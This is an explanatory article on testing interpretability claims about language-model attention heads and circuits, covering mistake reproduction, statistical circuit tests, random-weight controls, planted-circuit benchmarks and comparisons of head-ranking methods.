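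The general-text set contains heads that arithmetic shares with other text. Removing it raises the general loss by 1.6 nats, which makes a typical token about five times less likely. When only these heads remain, the model predicts web pages fairly well but can't do arithmetic. The set would look like the better result if we measured only how much its removal lowers arithmetic accuracy, because its necessity is slightly higher, at (75 − 9)/80 = 83%.

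The redundant set is relevant even though removing it does no more damage than removing random heads, because the last row shows that it can solve 68% of the problems on its own. Suppose a researcher now ranks the remaining heads and finds a second set. Suppose also that accuracy is 75% after removing only the second set, 8% after removing both, and 72% after removing the first set and a random set in place of the second. These results would mean that either set is enough, so an engineer could delete one of them but not both.

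An accuracy of 76% on 500 problems can vary by about two points by chance, so the difference between 77% and 76% is too small to interpret. Real results will often mix the three patterns.

### Checking the mistakes as well

A reduced model can match the intact one in accuracy and still work differently. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this with circuits, sets of components or connections meant to reproduce a behaviour. On the name task in GPT-2 small, with everything outside the circuit set to its average, four circuits agreed with the intact model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of its mistakes.

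The best-known circuit for this task, the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand, reproduced only 15.2% of the model's mistakes. Each prompt has only two candidate names, so the circuit gave the right answer on the other 84.8%, which means it does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. Zhang and colleagues added back 63 combinations of head and token position that the circuit had left out. On new prompts, this raised the share of mistakes reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

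Part of the gap arises because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, where any small change can flip the choice. Comparing mistakes with correct answers that were equally close to a tie narrowed several gaps on science questions, but gaps remained for every circuit tested on the name task. Next-token loss on correct solutions also rewards right answers, so gates fitted to it could leave out heads that cause errors. Comparing wrong answers takes no extra runs, but it does require enough problems for the model to get a reasonable number wrong.

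### Statistical tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets out three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full model on about as many prompts as the full model outscores it.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a path added at random.

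The study applied the three tests to six circuits. Two circuits, from models that researchers had built by hand to contain a known circuit, passed all three tests. In very small models, an induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for the name task and for choosing a later year in sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", passed none. Removing about 20% of the connections in the name circuit or 50% of those in the year circuit had little effect.

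A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data fail to show a difference, so a bad circuit could pass if the test used too few prompts. The study didn't measure how often that happens.

The published circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits matched the full model more closely than random circuits containing 90% of its connections. Random circuits that large are easier to beat than their size suggests, because they usually lack something essential. If a task needs 20 particular heads, a random 90% of all heads includes all 20 only about 12% of the time.

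Removing any of the four published circuits did more damage than removing random connections from outside it. But when outputs were replaced with those from altered prompts, removing all of GPT-2 did less damage than removing just the name or year circuit. This didn't happen when outputs were replaced with zeros. The study concludes that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

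### Running the same analysis on a randomised network

If a researcher tests 1,024 useless heads at the 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons, about 51 will pass by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated the same mistake by showing photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because they deliberately left out the correction, they found apparently meaningful brain activity.

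*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, which can't have learned the capability. One experiment trained simple classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using the internal activations of BERT, an early language model. The classifiers beat guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Much of the information they used was presumably already in the words of the reviews.

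To test a head ranking, the researcher would randomise the model's weights, refit the gates and count the heads labelled "facilitating". If the count is as high as in the trained model, the number of facilitating heads is little evidence about the capability. Twenty such fits might take a few hours.

Passing this test is weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges, because a random network can't write English either. Beating it doesn't distinguish heads that do arithmetic from heads that help with grammar. A stricter control keeps the trained model and corrupts the target text. For example, both mentions of 42 in the pens solution could become 57. Heads that help with English, LaTeX or copying would still lower the loss, but heads that help multiply correctly would raise it. Any head whose gate stays open on both versions is probably helping with something other than the calculation.

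### Models with a known circuit

Researchers can also test a method on a model whose circuit they already know. Tracr compiles a short program, such as one for reversing a list, into the weights of a transformer, but these weights look quite unlike those of a trained model. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore trains new transformers to carry out the same steps in chosen components and to keep the output the same when other components are changed. It contains 85 models based on Tracr programs and one 24-head model based on a simplified version of the name circuit.

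Such models are not always easy to make. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 further cases, and only eight passed its checks.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared three methods for finding connections on 16 InterpBench models. Missed connections made up 72% to 81% of the methods' errors, and false connections made up the rest. These results don't show that false positives are rare in general, because InterpBench's training ensures that components outside the circuit don't affect the output. The models therefore have almost no equivalent of a head that helps with every sentence, which makes them a better test of whether a method misses heads than of whether it selects too many.

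### How well benchmarks separate methods

*MIB* compares methods on four kinds of task in four pretrained models, and also on a small model with a planted name circuit. For each method, it keeps the top 0.1% of connections, then 0.2%, and so on up to all of them, and calculates

faithfulness = (lead with the circuit − lead with nothing) / (lead of the full model − lead with nothing)

where the lead is how far the right answer's logit exceeds that of the answer to an altered prompt. One summary, CPR, averages faithfulness over all sizes. The other, CMD, averages its distance from 1. If a circuit raises the lead above its value with nothing by twice as much as the full model does, its faithfulness is 2. This improves CPR but counts as an error of 1 in CMD.

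The table gives CMD, where lower is better, and for the planted circuit the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Name task, GPT-2 small | Name task, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | AUC on the planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| Gradients | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
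| Integrated gradients, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, varying activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Fitted mask on connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients, whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The benchmark clearly separates most methods from random scores, but it barely separates the best ones on the name task. The method that best recovered the planted circuit did worse on the hard science questions than the other two gradient methods that score connections. Patching each connection did best on GPT-2 but worse than guessing on the planted circuit, perhaps partly because it ran on fewer examples.

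Whole components score badly partly because including a head counts as including all its outgoing connections, so these figures can't show whether ranking heads is worse than ranking connections.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries from three teams. One team averaged four methods, which raised CPR on GPT-2's name task to 2.43, so its circuits had on average almost two and a half times the faithfulness of the full model. That entry covered only three of the 11 model-task pairs. Another team resampled the data and dropped connections whose scores kept switching between helpful and harmful. The same filter would be easy to try with heads.

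Vaidyanathan and colleagues provide a more direct comparison for attention heads, using five tasks in each of three models. Their summary score gives more weight to small sets of heads and no credit for outperforming the full model. Higher is better in every column.

| Ranking method | Damage when the set is removed | Performance when only the set is kept | Net of damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
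| JuntaLearner (their method) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner learns from the effects of removing whole sets of heads, yet patching heads one at a time did almost as well. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage was speed on Llama 3.1 8B, where it took about 15 minutes and patching took 97. MAttr learns by changing everything outside the set, and it comes closest to the leading methods when the test keeps only the set. This is another reason to test a ranking with a measure that differs from the objective used to fit it.

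Which ranking scores better can also depend on the summary metric. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show two rankings for the same grammar task. The first works with very few components, while the second does nothing until about 1% are included and then overshoots. The second scores better on CPR and CMD, but the first scores better on the summary metric that Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose, by 0.76 to 0.59.

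### What these controls can't show about large models

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Testing on a planted circuit can show that a method is faulty, but a method that passes may still fail on a model with a thousand heads, many substitutes and many functions per head. Benchmarks on pretrained models avoid the artificial setting, but they score a circuit's behavior and can't compare the circuit with a known correct one.

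The tests also cover only the prompts, tasks and replacement outputs that the researcher chose. No list of unrelated tasks is complete, and failing to find a second set of heads that works doesn't prove that none exists.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

An engineer who wants to prune a model or shrink its cache needs the least evidence about mechanism. The reduced model has to stay accurate on a wide range of tasks, including long answers and multi-step reasoning, but the heads don't have to be specific to one ability or be the only set that would work as well. The tests have to use exactly the change that users will get, so replacing the heads' outputs with their averages isn't enough if the final model will replace them with zeros. A comparison with random pruning shows whether the ranking was worth computing.

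To claim that a particular head takes part in a capability, a researcher needs evidence about that head, not just evidence that a set containing it works, because half the connections in the published year circuit weren't needed. Removing the head should lower accuracy on held-out problems more than removing other heads from its layer does, after correcting for the number of heads tested. For a suspected backup head, the researcher should make this comparison with the main heads already removed. A head can take part in the capability even if it also helps with other tasks.

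Saying where a capability is located requires all six tests. The set of heads should be necessary beyond matched random sets, able to do most of the task alone, and much less important on other tasks. These results should hold across formats and repeated fits. A search for a second set should fail, or the claim should name both sets. Even then, the evidence supports only a narrow claim, such as "this model relies on these 60 heads for two-digit multiplication in the formats tested", and not the claim that these heads are where the model does maths.
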